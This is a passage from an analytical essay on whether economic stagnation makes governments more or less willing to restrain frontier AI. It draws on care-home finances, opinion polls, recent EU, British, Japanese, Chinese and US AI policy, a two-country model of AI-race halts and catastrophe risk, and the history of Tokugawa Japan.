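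Debt adds a separate cost. In a leveraged buyout, an investment firm buys a company mainly with borrowed money and uses the company's income to repay the debt. Three of Britain's five largest care home chains were bought this way in the decade before the briefing. At the five largest chains owned by private equity firms, interest took 16% of the average weekly fee. A chain with debts like these needs rising revenue even if it has no more residents than before. Southern Cross, a chain with 31,000 beds, collapsed in 2011.

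The researchers recommend limits on debt and suggest moving to non-profit or public ownership, which would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a care home charges £1,000 a week, including £160 for interest, and a new owner could avoid all the interest and cut the fee to £840. If the home's other costs rise by 1.5% a year after inflation, the fee will be back at £1,000 in about 12 years. In practice the saving would be smaller, because any owner has to pay for the buildings.

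Stronger AI would not necessarily make care more affordable either. If it raised productivity and wages everywhere except in care, fees would rise faster, although families and taxpayers would also have more money to pay them. If it put many people out of work, care homes could recruit more easily, but the government would have to support those who didn't find new jobs. Kallis and colleagues argue that there are ways to pay for care without rising revenue, but that private owners' interests obstruct them. Britain could adopt some of these methods whether or not anyone trains stronger models.

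### Older people's stake in faster medicine

Better medicine could do more than robots to reduce the need for care. The share of people with dementia roughly doubles with every five years of age after 65, so a treatment that delayed it by five years would eventually cut the number of patients by about half. Longer lives would also mean more years of pensions, unless people worked longer. Many could, since Bassanini and colleagues report that 70% of the increase in life expectancy at 60 since 2000 consisted of healthy years.

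If a stronger AI model would lead to major new treatments, people between about 50 and 75 have the most to lose from a long halt. Suppose the treatments would arrive in 15 years without a halt, since drugs usually take at least a decade to get from the laboratory to patients. A 60-year-old in a rich country can expect to live another 23 years, about 17 of them in good health, and would probably benefit. If a ten-year halt delayed the treatments to 25 years from now, about half of today's 60-year-olds would die before they arrived. Most 30-year-olds would live to see the treatments with or without the halt, and very few 85-year-olds would in either case.

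Older people also have fewer years to lose in a catastrophe than their grandchildren. Someone aged 60 who cared only about their own lifespan might reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for someone aged 20. Most people care about their families, so this selfish calculation overstates how much risk they would want to take. That calculation also assumes that medicine needs frontier AI, although specialised systems such as AlphaFold could keep improving during a halt. But a system that could plan and run an entire drug research programme might be so capable that a halt would have to cover it too.

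## Does stagnation make voters and governments more or less willing to restrain AI?

A 60-year-old accountant may hope that stronger AI will bring new medicines and also fear that it will take over accounting. Slow growth can add to both hopes and fears. Voters and governments that have waited years for higher incomes find the promise of growth attractive, but workers in a stagnating economy also find it harder to get new work if they lose their jobs.

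### Sharing out an economy that doesn't grow

Growth lets a government give more to one group without taking anything from the others. Suppose a country spends 10% of its income on older people and raises that share to 11% over five years. If the economy grows by 2% a year, everyone else's income still rises by 9%. If the economy doesn't grow, everyone else ends up 1% poorer. The government then has to defend a cut, so it has a strong reason to welcome anything that might bring growth back.

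Benjamin Friedman, a Harvard economist, argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth also changes how people treat each other. In a later essay, *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007), he wrote that people compare their living standards with their own past and with other people's, and that doing well on one comparison makes the other matter less. A nurse whose pay rises every year may not mind that a neighbour earns more. If her pay stops rising, she can only feel better off by getting ahead of the neighbour, and she may become less generous to the poor and more hostile to immigrants.

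Friedman's evidence is historical. The United States passed harsh immigration quotas in 1921 and 1924 after two downturns, and it reformed immigration in 1965 during a long expansion. The Nazi party won only 2.8% of the German vote in 1928, before the Depression. But Friedman also lists exceptions, above all the United States in the 1930s, where the Depression strengthened democracy, perhaps because so many people suffered together. A 2006 review of his book in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, also titled *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, finds some of the evidence unconvincing.

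If Friedman is right, people in a stagnant country care more about their relative position, and they may compare themselves with foreigners as well as neighbours. They might accept slower AI progress if no other country moved ahead, but resent watching Americans or Chinese grow rich from AI. Stagnation would then reduce support for unilateral restraint more than for mutual restraint.

### Zero-sum thinking

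Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one group can gain only at another's expense. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) measured it among 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements about ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, income classes, and trade, and their answers were combined into an index from 0 to 1. The trade statement, for example, was that when two countries trade, if one makes more money, the other generally makes less.

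People who scored higher on zero-sum thinking tended to favour redistribution, but also stricter limits on immigration. People whose families had moved up the income ladder scored lower. To see whether national growth has a similar effect, Chinoy and colleagues compared the scores of 91,029 people in an international survey with how fast income per person had grown in their country during their first 20 years. Those who grew up with faster growth were less zero-sum, but the difference was tiny. Two extra percentage points of growth a year were associated with a score about 0.007 lower. This is only a correlation, so something else about those decades might explain it.

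None of the questions was about AI, and zero-sum thinking could lower or raise support for restraining it. People who believe that one country's gain is another's loss may want to beat China to stronger AI, while those who believe that the rich gain at everyone else's expense may want to stop AI companies from getting richer.

*Prepare developed democracies for long-run economic slowdowns* (Burgess, Carrico and colleagues, 2021) points out that a completely stagnant economy is zero-sum in money terms. It reviews research linking slower growth to lower social trust, less support for governments in office and for democratic institutions, and more conflict. The link is partly due to distrust and conflict slowing growth. Trust matters for restraining AI because a government would be asking voters to give up income now to avoid a disaster that might never happen. In the United States, the share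 of people who trust the federal government fell from nearly 80% in the mid-1960s to below 20% in recent years.

Slow growth also affects countries differently. Youth unemployment in Italy has been around 30% since the early 1980s, but in Japan it was 4% in 2019. Burgess and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Japan's shortage of workers and its strong norms against layoffs. A young Italian might therefore be more eager for growth than a young Japanese person, though both economies are stagnating.

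Naudé (2023) gives a harsher account in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*. He argues that the West has been approaching a degrowth economy since the 1970s and that more degrowth would only worsen its conflicts. With output almost fixed, he says, people compete over what already exists, and firms innovate mainly to keep competitors out. One of the futures he contrasts with degrowth is a leap in prosperity from AGI, so his worry about stagnation leads directly to hope in frontier AI.

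Naudé overstates how fixed output is, since even slow growth adds up over decades. He also treats stagnation as evidence of what degrowth would be like, although the societies he studies wanted growth and got little of it. But Kallis and colleagues also cite the social and political risks of slowdowns as a reason to study post-growth, so he and they agree that slow growth is dangerous for a country that hasn't prepared for it.

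### Why a stagnant society might prefer safety

Drawing on other writers, Naudé also says that Western societies have become more risk-averse and more hostile to radical innovation. Such societies might refuse frontier AI even if they badly needed growth.

Age could have a similar effect. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of those under 30. Many retired people have a home and a secure pension, so they have less to gain from a boom than a young person starting a career. Chinoy and colleagues also find that older Americans are less inclined to zero-sum thinking, which might make them less anxious about falling behind.

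Workers have a more direct reason for caution. A translator who loses work to AI has a fair chance of finding something else in a fast-growing economy, but may never earn as much again in a stagnating one. But concern about AI doesn't follow growth rates closely. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in both Italy and the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, although the American economy had grown much faster. Only 16% were more concerned than excited in South Korea, where growth had slowed sharply.

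Fear for jobs also tends to produce limits on how AI is used, which do not restrain frontier development. After striking in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI in screenwriting, but these did not force any developer to delay a model. To support restraint on development, voters would have to worry about what future models might do as well as who uses today's models.

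Voters who distrust AI companies may expect a few shareholders to collect most of the gains from AI, and so believe they would lose little from a halt. They may be just as suspicious of a government that promises to enforce the halt fairly.

### Polls that name no price

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI down, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development.

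Europeans give similar answers about growth in general. The European Values Study asks whether people would put the environment first, even if growth slowed and some people lost their jobs, or put growth and jobs first. Paulson and Büchs (2022) found that an average of about 60% across 34 countries chose the environment. They count this as support for post-growth, although someone can put the environment first and still want the economy to grow.

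These questions mention slower progress or slower growth, but not how much slower. If a halt cut yearly growth from 1.5% to 1%, a household now earning €40,000 would earn about €2,200 a year less after ten years than it would without the halt. A poll that included this figure would better test support for restraint, especially if it also described the danger the halt might prevent.

German opinion on climate policy suggests how support for restraining AI might change in a weak economy. Clean Energy Wire's *Fewer people in Germany ready to accept economic losses to save climate* reports that the share of Germans willing to accept lower growth to protect the climate fell from nearly 65% in 2022 to a slim majority of about 52% in late 2025. Germany's economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024, and over roughly the same period as the fall in support, the economy overtook the climate as people's biggest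 worry. Stagnation is a plausible cause, but so are the high energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Private doubts in the German parliament

Politicians may have doubts about growth that never reach policy. In 2011 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a commission on growth, prosperity and quality of life. Its members disagreed about much, but in 2013 they accepted that growth is only a means to other goals. *Das Wachstumsparadigma im Deutschen Bundestag* (Rivera, Saalbach and colleagues, 2016) examined whether the next parliament talked about growth in that way. The study drew on an analysis of 120 official documents, interviews with 17 members and a survey of 225 people who worked for members.

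*Dogma statt Debatte* (Rivera and Zucher, 2018) found that the documents presented growth as a goal in itself 1,009 times and as a means to something else 86 times. Only 13 passages said that growth creates jobs, the most obvious reason to want it. In private, members' views varied much more. Two of the 17 members, a Green and a conservative, gave careful reasons for doubting growth, and three others rejected it instinctively. Of the staff, 83% wanted a debate about alternative ideas of growth. The documents contained no such debate and no trace of the commission's agreement.

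*Growth in parliament* (Rivera, 2018) calls this way of talking "inert" because it doesn't respond to what members believe. Rivera links it to governments' decision to adopt growth as a goal, which they made partly to avoid fights over distribution. Anyone who questions growth therefore risks reopening those fights. If Rivera is right, a politician who proposed to give up AI-driven growth would also need a plan for sharing what the country already has.

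The 17 members were not a representative sample, and the study measured language rather than laws. Government statements mentioned growth as a goal 52 times per 10,000 words, compared with twice in the committee reports on which legislation is based. An opposition budget specialist told the researchers that members don't argue for a particular law on the grounds that it would increase growth. So a minister may mention growth out of habit, even if the decision has some other cause.

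Rivera and Zucher's history of the German growth debate gives mixed evidence on how stagnation affects opinion. A wave of criticism of growth in the 1990s faded under mass unemployment, but a new one followed the 2008 financial crisis. Some members of the European Parliament hold views close to degrowth, while EU policy has remained committed to environmentally friendly growth.

### From the Draghi report to a delayed AI Act

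Recent AI policy in five economies gives a rough test of both arguments. The growth figures below are the IMF's April 2026 forecasts.

| | Growth in 2026 | Did officials cite growth? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1.3% | Yes, along with practical problems | Later rules for AI use, and more money for frontier development |
| United Kingdom | 0.8% | Yes for its AI plan, less clearly for the missing law | No sign of a promised law on frontier developers by the end of 2025 |
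| Japan | 0.7% | Yes | More support for both development and use |
| China | 4.4% | Yes | Mainly a push for wider use |
| United States | 2.3% | Not as a reason for the delays | Delayed and withdrawn frontier models |

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Three months later Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness. He blamed weak productivity for the widening gap between European and American output, and argued that complicated technology rules, including some in the AI Act, were holding companies back. In September 2025 he called for pausing the act's next stage, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI.

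Two months later, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a plan to simplify the EU's digital laws. These rules cover, for example, systems that analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The final law took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery to August 2028.

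Weak growth was part of the background to the Digital Omnibus on AI, but officials also gave more practical reasons for it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists its aims as simplifying rules, reducing the burden on business and solving problems in applying the AI Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* adds that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. A government might delay a law for that reason even in a booming economy. The law's official title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), mentions simplification but not growth or competitiveness.

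The delay applied to rules on the use of AI. The act's rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that covers AI compliance. These rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but allow them to keep training stronger models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the law as a broad pause in regulation. The law also bans some further uses of AI and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

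Self-interest may help explain this pattern. The delay relieves many European banks, employers and software firms, whereas the rules for frontier models fall mostly on American companies. An EU worried about its own growth therefore had more to gain from delaying the rules that affect many European firms than from relaxing those for frontier models.

Concern about growth has affected the EU's approach to frontier AI mainly through spending. In February 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train very large models. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy*, the note for EU finance ministers, also raises the possibility of public support for data centres and chip supplies, because individual firms have little reason to pay for costly alternatives to foreign models. The EU has kept its safety rules for frontier developers while trying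 to create European ones.

### Britain, Japan and China

Britain is the clearest example of a country that promised rules for frontier developers and did not deliver them. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Once in office, it made growth its main mission. Its AI plan of January 2025 cited an IMF estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth if the country fully embraced it. By the end of 2025, the government had not introduced the promised law. But The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it to stay in line with the Trump administration, so diplomacy may have mattered as much as growth.

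Japan passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. The government worried that Japan was behind in both and said it wanted to make the country the world's friendliest place for AI. It later included AI and semiconductors among 17 strategic fields for growth. The law has no fines for developers. But Japan had previously relied on voluntary guidelines, so stagnation did not lead it to abandon a limit on frontier development.

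China's government links AI to growth even more openly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to get AI agents and smart devices to more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. That target covers the use of AI, but Chinese leaders have also called for self-reliance, which includes training powerful models at home. Brookings' *Is China's economy broken?*, a podcast from October 2026, discusses why growth is slowing despite rapid technological breakthroughs. Slower growth may make the government more eager for AI, but fear of depending on American technology would give it a reason to build frontier models even if growth returned to 8%.

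### American growth and delayed models

In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", even though the US economy is growing faster than Europe's. This suggests that slow growth is not the main reason governments refuse to restrain AI, because if it were, the United States should find restraint easier than Europe does.

The same administration has interfered with frontier companies more directly than the EU has. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security,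 calls the result a licensing system in practice.

These measures delayed access to finished models but did not limit the training of stronger ones, so they were only partial restraint. They still show that a government that generally opposes regulation can stop a frontier product within days. Strong growth may have made the delays easier to accept, but export controls are a tool of security policy, and a security scare might have produced the same response in a recession.

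### Did slow growth cause these policies?

Slow growth can't by itself explain why the EU first tightened its AI rules and then moved to loosen them, because growth was slow both times. EU output grew by about 1% or less in both 2023 and 2024, when the EU negotiated and adopted the AI Act, and only a little faster in 2025, when the Commission proposed to delay parts of it. Draghi's report may have changed what politicians thought was causing the stagnation. Companies were also lobbying for a delay, and the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules.

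Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of growth either. The United States and China have the leading developers, so they can restrain far more than Japan can. Because Britain and the EU both watch what Washington does, their decisions are not independent tests. All five governments also want growth, so their behaviour may show how stagnation affects a society that still seeks it, but not how a post-growth society would treat frontier AI.

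Slow growth does not always lead governments to drop AI rules. South Korea's growth had slowed when its parliament passed a law in December 2024 that supports the AI industry and also requires developers of the most powerful models to manage their risks. The law took effect in January 2026, but the government put off fines for at least a year to give companies time to adjust.

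## Could one country hold back while its rivals advance?

A government with its voters' support and a balanced budget might still abandon restraint because it feared a foreign rival. A country can get richer and still become less secure if a hostile power gets richer faster.

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One holds back frontier AI and grows by 1% a year. Its rival presses ahead and spends 3% of its output on defence. The table shows how they compare after 25 years.

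| Rival's growth | Size of the rival's economy, relative to the slower one | Share of output the slower country needs to match the rival's defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1.08 times | 3.2% |
| 3% | 1.6 times | 4.9% |
| 10% | 8.4 times | 25% |

The gap in the first row is about what official estimates of AI's effect on growth imply, and the slower country could easily afford it. Closing the gap in the second row would take somewhat less than the United States spent on defence in the mid-1980s. Keeping up with a growth explosion abroad would take a quarter of the slower country's output. Hardly any country has spent that much on defence outside a major war, so the slower country would be unable to keep up.

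AI may also bring military advantages that have little to do with GDP. A model that found flaws in the software of a rival's power stations might decide a war without adding anything to growth. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive power. If AI could find the submarines that carry a country's nuclear missiles, that country could lose its ability to retaliate by falling behind. If AI mainly helped small groups make weapons, a lead over other states would offer much less protection, and every government would have more reason to want a slower pace.

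Nuclear weapons make a country's security depend less on the size of its economy. North Korea has a tiny economy and can still deter the United States. A nuclear power could therefore accept a good deal of relative economic decline, provided its rival's AI did not threaten its deterrent.

### Growth as a Cold War aim

Realists in international relations hold that a country should ideally outgrow its competitors so that it can afford a larger military. In *Dealing with dangerous abundance*, Hasselbalch and Kranke (2024) object that international relations scholars have treated the need for growth as natural and have barely engaged with post-growth ideas.

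Growth is a fairly recent goal of government. *From Pre-Analytic Axiom to ‘Core State Imperative’ and Dominant ‘Commonsense’* (Barry, 2018) describes how parties of both left and right came to treat it as essential. American and British officials developed national income statistics partly to manage their war economies. After 1945 the United States made freer trade a condition of Marshall aid to Western Europe. It then used the organisation that became the OECD to spread growth policies among its allies.

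In November 1959 US Secretary of State Christian Herter wrote to President Eisenhower that the free world's growth rate "must be increased in the face of the Communist threat". He warned that slower growth and trade disputes would weaken NATO. Western governments also wanted to show their own citizens and newly independent countries that capitalism could deliver more than communism. Barry, following the historian Matthias Schmelzer, calls the OECD the economic arm of NATO.

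Barry also argues that growth served a wealthy elite, because it let governments avoid redistributing income. Herter's memo is direct evidence for the military motive, but the argument about the elite relies more on who benefited from growth.

Barry concludes that societies chose growth for political reasons and can choose differently. But if rivalry with another power was one of those reasons, a country can't end that rivalry by changing its own goals. The Soviet Union kept up with the United States militarily for decades with a much smaller economy. By most Western estimates it spent more than a tenth of its output on its armed forces, and its citizens went without many consumer goods. A post-growth country facing a faster-growing rival could likewise end up sacrificing care and public services it had hoped to expand.

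### Could Europe defend itself without growth?

Post-growth researchers have written little about this problem. Kallis and colleagues call geopolitics a blind spot in research on the politics of post-growth, and name capital flight and a loss of geopolitical power as risks for a country that moves first. Lazard's *Degrowth Needs a Strong Geopolitical and Geo-economic Proposition* (2023) makes the same criticism and adds that China and Russia use their economic strength to change how poorer countries are governed. Her later *Planetary vs International Security* (2026) places growth at the centre of a dilemma between protecting the planet and protecting the state.

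The Green European Foundation, which is linked to Europe's Green parties, set up a project to bring critics of growth together with foreign policy thinkers. It argues that an EU without growth could more easily reduce its imports of energy and materials, which would make it harder to blackmail. That is plausible for oil and rare metals, but it doesn't apply to AI chips and models, which a European hospital or army might need more of even if the continent used less of everything else.

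In a 2023 interview with Richard Wouters for this project, the Belgian strategist Sven Biscop rejected the choice between defence and welfare spending, because a welfare state needs an army to protect it and an army needs a stable society behind it. He thought Europe could get much more defence for its money. A country with ten fighter aircraft needs an airfield, a training school and air traffic control, just as a country with a hundred does. Belgium and the Netherlands already share naval headquarters, training and maintenance, which lets them send more ships to sea on the same budget. Biscop cited estimates that deeper integration could save €20 billion to €120 billion a year, when EU countries were spending a little over €200 billion a year on defence. The upper figure looks optimistic, since integration costs money before it saves any.

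Biscop guardedly supports a Europe without growth. He warns the EU not to erode its power too far relative to others, because even a perfect society will not last if it can't defend itself. He has waited 25 years for European armies to integrate and doubts the end of growth would make them do it.

In another interview, Wouters spoke to Hans Stegeman, chief economist of the Dutch bank Triodos, and Trineke Palm, a security expert who runs a Christian party's think tank. Stegeman calls GDP a poor measure of power. He says that Russia has a modest GDP but a huge army, and that Europe would still be one of the richest places on Earth if its economy shrank. Calling Russia's GDP modest understates its resources, because soldiers and shells cost less there. Adjusted for lower prices, its economy is at least as large as Germany's. But Stegeman is right that a rich country can choose to spend more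 on defence.

The choice would be harder without growth. In 2025 NATO members agreed to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2035. For a country that now spends 2%, the increase would take up about one year's growth at the EU's present rate. If output stayed flat, the whole increase would have to come from existing spending. If output shrank by 0.7% a year, as it does by the end of the French degrowth simulation, a defence budget that began at 3.5% of GDP would rise to 4.2% after 25 years without buying anything more. The Washington Times (2022) argued in an article critical of degrowth that voters will accept higher defence spending only if the economy grows. Poland has nearly doubled the share of GDP it spends on defence since 2022 with broad public support, but its economy was growing quickly.

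Neither interview deals with a rival that has much better AI. Pooling would help Europe buy drones and train specialised military systems, which it could do without developing frontier AI. Pooling would help less if the most capable general models turned out to be decisive in cyberattacks or weapons research.

In *Game Theory and Degrowth's Dilemma*, Alexander asks whether a state that embraces degrowth while its rivals grow and arm themselves is simply surrendering power. He answers that it would still gain resilience. A town that grows more of its food and uses less fuel is better prepared for an ecological breakdown, whatever other towns do. The argument applies poorly to AI. Training no frontier models does not protect a country from a dangerous model trained elsewhere, although the money saved could pay for better cyber defences and stocks of medicine.

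### How long could a leader pause?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the laboratory model from earlier sections to two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's publications, products and leaks. In a simplified version of the model,

follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

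where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is its distance behind the leader, and *δ* (delta) is the share of that distance it closes each month through diffusion. If the leader halts when the distance is *G*₀, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*) / *δ*

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind the leader and gains 16.7 points a month, 3.4 through its own research and 13.3 through diffusion. At a constant speed, it would catch up in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn from the leader. The follower covers the first 50 points in just under four months and the other 50 in just over eight, so catching up takes 12 months, twice its original lag.

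However, Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and worked backwards to find the amount of diffusion consistent with both, so the 12 months is not a prediction. The table gives the main inputs to the full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
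| Catch-up time after a halt | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Leader's development at full speed | 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Compute | Doubles every 6 months, even during a pause | Gan's assumption |
| Follower's safety research | Adds knowledge half as fast as the leader's | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the follower's early progress that comes from diffusion | 81% | Calculated from the other inputs |

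These inputs imply a very weak follower, whose own research is worth what the leader could do with 1.7% of its own compute. Estimates from 2025, however, put China's AI computing power at roughly a fifth of America's. A follower that can do more of its own research catches up sooner. With half the leader's compute and no diffusion, it would need six months, and with equal compute it would need 4.4 months. The United States might therefore have much less than a year before China caught up.

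A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. To stay ahead, it has to advance at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the model, this takes about 0.85% of the leader's compute. If the leader uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The shared rule that was safest for three competing laboratories limited research to 0.06% of compute. That is too little to stay ahead of a foreign follower, which would overtake the country in less than 14 months.

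### When domestic limits make the world less safe

The next table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower races. In the first column of results, the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes developing its AI, for example because it uses that AI to protect the world from the other country's. In the second, each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development.

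| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on stronger models and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
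| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |

A halt with safety research looks very effective in the first column but almost useless in the second. Gan explicitly assumes that the winner ends all danger. This is generous, because the winner would have to stop a nuclear-armed rival's programme without starting a war, or persuade the rival to accept help. Sharing safety research would be less drastic. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk in the second column after a 12-month halt would fall from 94% to 47%.

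When Gan leaves the follower out, the last two policies reduce the risk from the leader's own development, which falls from 75% to 65% and 68%. With the follower in the race, they raise the total risk above that of an unrestrained race. In the model, the last three months of full-speed development account for three-quarters of the danger, so a ceiling on monthly risk does little at first and then slows the leader just as its AI becomes most dangerous. The follower catches up during this long final stretch, and two very capable programmes then run at the same time, one with much weaker safety research. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

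Spreading the delay over the whole period avoids much of this problem. So does an early halt, because the leader stops while its models are less dangerous and restarts with more compute and more safety knowledge. A government that cares about foreign rivals might therefore prefer an early halt to a rule that tightens as models improve, even if the rule looks safer at home.

In the model, the leader can also be overtaken and still finish first. If it halts for 36 months, the follower passes it, but the leader retakes the lead after restarting because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from and is slow at its own research. A real follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would be harder to catch, and it could use a temporary lead to steal secrets or attack data centres.

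The leader can gain time by making diffusion harder, for instance by protecting its models from theft. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader uses the extra time to pause, the risk in the first column falls from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip export controls might, adds about a month and a half to the catch-up time. Gan doesn't count the cost of either policy, and a rival might respond to export controls by investing more in its own chips.

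For a low-growth economy, the model's most doubtful input may be the growth of compute. The leader regains its advantage after a pause because it keeps building data centres throughout. Private investors would be reluctant to fund these if the government had halted the AI systems they were counting on. A stagnating country with heavy debts might be unable to replace that money, and a post-growth country with an energy cap might not want to.

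### Would a rival slow down too?

Gan's follower sticks to its plan whatever the leader does. Real governments react to each other, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Their results are more encouraging for a country that wants to slow down first. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), if one company convincingly commits to a slower, safer path, its competitors should slow down too. A company less afraid of losing can put more of its resources into safety, and all the companies may end up better off.

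In the same model, when there are enough competitors, each expects to lose on average from achieving AGI but keeps racing because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hurt it just as much. Governments could reason the same way. A racing model from RAND, an American research institute, suggests that the incentives will keep favouring speed until countries can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the dangers.

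A government can usually reverse its own policy, whereas a company can make commitments that courts enforce. A rival may also doubt that a government's policy of restraint is real. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly because some Soviet officials believed the Americans were still cheating. The United States could accept the risk of a rival keeping biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Giving up a technology would be harder if a rival might use it to weaken that deterrent.

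### Followers, and countries with nothing to halt

If only China, the follower, halted, the total risk in Gan's model would fall only from 80% to 75%, the risk from the United States alone. If each country's danger lasts until it finishes, the total would fall from 99% to 75%. The larger benefit would be indirect, because the United States would no longer have a rival to fear and could slow down a great deal, though China could not make it do so.

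Diffusion would make such a halt easier to reverse. Suppose the follower in the simplified example stops for a year while the leader keeps going, and falls from six months behind to 18. When it starts again, it has much more to learn from the leader, and after ten months it is only about nine months behind. The example probably overstates how fast a country could recover, because the country would need chips and experienced researchers to use what it learned. Catching up would also come too late if the leader had already used its AI to gain a lasting advantage.

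Countries with no frontier developer give up the least by holding back. Italy can decide not to build one without closing a company or losing a lead, and its firms can keep using American or Chinese models. The danger is that Italy would depend on other countries for access. When the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, foreign customers had no say in the decision. Ukraine had learned how serious such dependence can be in March 2025, when the United States suspended intelligence sharing for about a week in wartime and cut off access to some commercial satellite images.

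A country can reduce this dependence without training frontier models. It can download open-weight models and run them in its own data centres, where no foreign government can switch them off. Since the best of these models are Chinese, an army would have to check them for hidden flaws. The country can also keep older systems working, buy from several suppliers, or rely on its suppliers needing something from it in return, as the Netherlands can with ASML's machines. These measures would not be enough if a foreign power had far stronger AI and was willing to use it for coercion. But a small country could rarely prevent that by racing, because it would probably lose.

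### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, is a famous case of a society that seemed to give up a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in very large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin told how Japan then returned to the sword for more than two centuries. He wrote the book partly to show that people could also give up nuclear weapons.

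Historians of Japan have since rejected much of this story. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell describes a countryside with plenty of guns, which villagers used to drive off the boar and deer that ate their crops. The authorities registered and licensed these guns but did not try to get rid of them. Lords kept guns in their castles, and samurai went on studying gunnery. But the guns largely stopped improving. The shogunate had ended a century of civil war and faced no serious foreign attack, so it had little reason to develop better weapons. Tonio Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that a long peace had a similar effect in China, while European states kept fighting one another and improved their guns and ships.

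Calling Japan a "closed country" is also an exaggeration. From the 1630s the shogunate banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese, but it kept trading with the Dutch and Chinese at Nagasaki and dealt regularly with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. The Dutch supplied news of the outside world. The population stayed close to 30 million from about 1720 to 1850, and output per person rose very slowly. Nobody had planned a steady-state economy, and harvest failures in the 1780s and 1830s caused terrible famines. But the rulers generally cared more about order than growth.

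This arrangement lasted while no stronger power wanted to break it. China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese officials. The shogunate withdrew its order to fire on foreign ships, and the Saga domain began casting iron cannon with the help of a Dutch manual. Japan was still far behind when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with four American warships, two of them steam-powered. The Dutch had warned the shogunate the year before that he was coming. In 1854 he returned with a larger fleet, and the shogunate agreed to open two ports.

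Tokugawa Japan is a weaker precedent for restraint on frontier AI than Perrin's story suggests, because its rulers never made a general decision to give up a dangerous technology. It is better evidence of how long a country can neglect military competition when distance protects it, and of how little a warning helps once the country has fallen far behind. Distance would not protect a country from a cyberattack, and AI improves far faster than muskets did.

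Japan caught up by importing foreign machines, advisers and ideas, and its navy destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905. But the treaties it signed in 1858 had exempted foreigners from its courts and limited the tariffs it could charge. It did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

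## Could rivals hold back together, and would slow growth help?

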